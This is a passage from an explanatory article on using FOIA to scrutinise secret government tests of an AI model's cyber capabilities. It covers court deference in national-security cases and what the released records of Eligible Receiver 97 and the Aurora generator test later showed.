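- **Appeal before suing.** Requesters have at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, and an official who won't release a whole report may agree to release one table.

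A requester who mainly wants someone competent to check the result could propose a review by cleared experts instead.

### What courts usually accept

On paper, FOIA favours the requester. The agency must justify withholding a record, and the judge is supposed to decide the question afresh. Under a 2016 amendment, agencies can use most exemptions only if they reasonably foresee harm from disclosure, although this adds little where another law already forbids release.

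In national security cases, judges usually defer to the agency on how much harm a disclosure would cause. They accept the agency's sworn explanation if it is reasonably detailed and plausible, and if nothing in the record contradicts it or suggests bad faith. They also presume that the agency has released everything it could separate from the withheld material, although a requester can rebut this with evidence.

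This deference can decide a case even when the secret seems minor. In 2012, a federal judge found the government's explanation unconvincing and ordered the US Trade Representative to release a classified document on its position in old trade negotiations. The appeals court reversed the decision the next year because it would not second-guess an official's prediction that release would harm future negotiations.

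Judges defer less to agencies on questions that don't require a prediction about national security, such as whether the search was adequate, whether a law cited under Exemption 3 covers this type of record, and whether a document is a draft or a final policy. The strongest challenge to ONCD would probably focus on those questions and on the August statements, which are the closest thing to contradictory evidence. But an anonymous official's remark to a reporter is weak evidence, and the government may argue that the official was mistaken.

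Judges can also read the disputed record in private. They are often reluctant to do so when a case involves thousands of pages, but the framework is seven pages long and would take a few minutes to read. A judge who read it could order the release of only its harmless paragraphs.

### What earlier secret tests looked like after release

Records from older tests offer some evidence about how reliable secret cyber claims are. Two American cases are especially relevant because officials used both to warn about attacks on the power grid.

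#### Eligible Receiver 97

In June 1997, the Pentagon's Joint Staff held a surprise exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. An NSA team played hackers working for hostile states and used publicly available tools and techniques. The following spring, the press reported that the team could have shut down the US power grid and crippled the military's command in the Pacific.

In *An Electronic Pearl Harbor? Not Likely* (1998), the writer George Smith complained that the Pentagon was making dramatic claims about the exercise while keeping the evidence secret. Outsiders could not tell which systems the team had entered and which attacks existed only in the exercise's script.

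John Hamre, who became deputy defense secretary soon after the exercise, clarified some of that when he spoke to the television programme *Frontline* in 2003. He said the team had to show that it knew how to take down the power system but was not allowed to do it. In 2018, the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, published declassified records of the exercise. They describe a broader event than most news stories had suggested, with mock terrorist attacks and hostage-taking as well as hacking.

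The claim about military computers has held up well. The NSA team did break into Defense Department systems, and the exercise helped persuade the Pentagon to set up its first joint unit for defending its networks. Nobody switched off any power, so the claim about the power grid was an inference from what the team knew. A fair headline in 1998 would have separated the two claims: "Testers broke into military computers and argued that similar methods could disrupt the power grid."

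Smith was therefore right to ask for evidence, but anyone who dismissed the whole exercise as hype because the evidence was missing would have been wrong about its most important result.

#### The Aurora generator test

The 2007 test at Idaho National Laboratory was a physical demonstration, so there was less doubt about what had happened. The team sent commands to a protective device that repeatedly disconnected a diesel generator from a power network and reconnected it when its rotation was out of step with the network. Each reconnection wrenched the generator back towards being in step. The leaked video shows it shaking and then pouring out smoke.

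A much larger claim spread with the video, with news reports discussing attackers blacking out a third of the country for months. Sceptics in the power industry replied that the video showed one generator in a staged test, that an attacker would first need access to the right equipment, and that many plants had protection that would prevent the damage.

The Aurora files that the Department of Homeland Security released by mistake in 2014 gave little support to sceptics who doubted that a cyberattack could physically destroy a generator. Engineers already knew that connecting a generator out of step with the grid could destroy it, and the Aurora test showed that someone could cause this with commands alone. The files also confirmed that officials had considered the danger at specific real sites. But a list of exposed sites doesn't show that an attacker could reach them all, or that the damage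 would spread across the country. To judge either claim, an outsider would need to know how each site was protected and how the wider grid would respond to losing it.

#### Two cases are not a fair sample

In both cases, the records supported a narrow technical claim better than the larger prediction built on it. It is reasonable, as a first guess, to expect the same of a claim about an AI model, but this pattern is not a measured success rate for secret tests.

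Two out of two would be weak evidence even from a random sample, since the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 16% to 100%. These cases were not chosen at random. People sought the Eligible Receiver records because the exercise was already famous, and Homeland Security released the Aurora files by accident. Few people would have requested records of a test that found nothing, and a test that exposed a weakness still in use today would probably remain classified even if the claim about it was accurate.

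The tests that are released could make secret claims look better or worse than they usually are. Agencies may be more willing to declassify tests that make them look competent or that justified a larger budget, while journalists and campaigners have more reason to pursue tests whose results they suspect were exaggerated. For a fairer sample, an agency would have to list all its cyber tests from one period, including those it abandoned, and let a reviewer with security clearance check the original claims about a random selection against the records.

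Results could also come out far too late to help anyone defend a network against an AI model that the government tests in 2026. The Aurora files took seven years to be released, and the Eligible Receiver records took 21.
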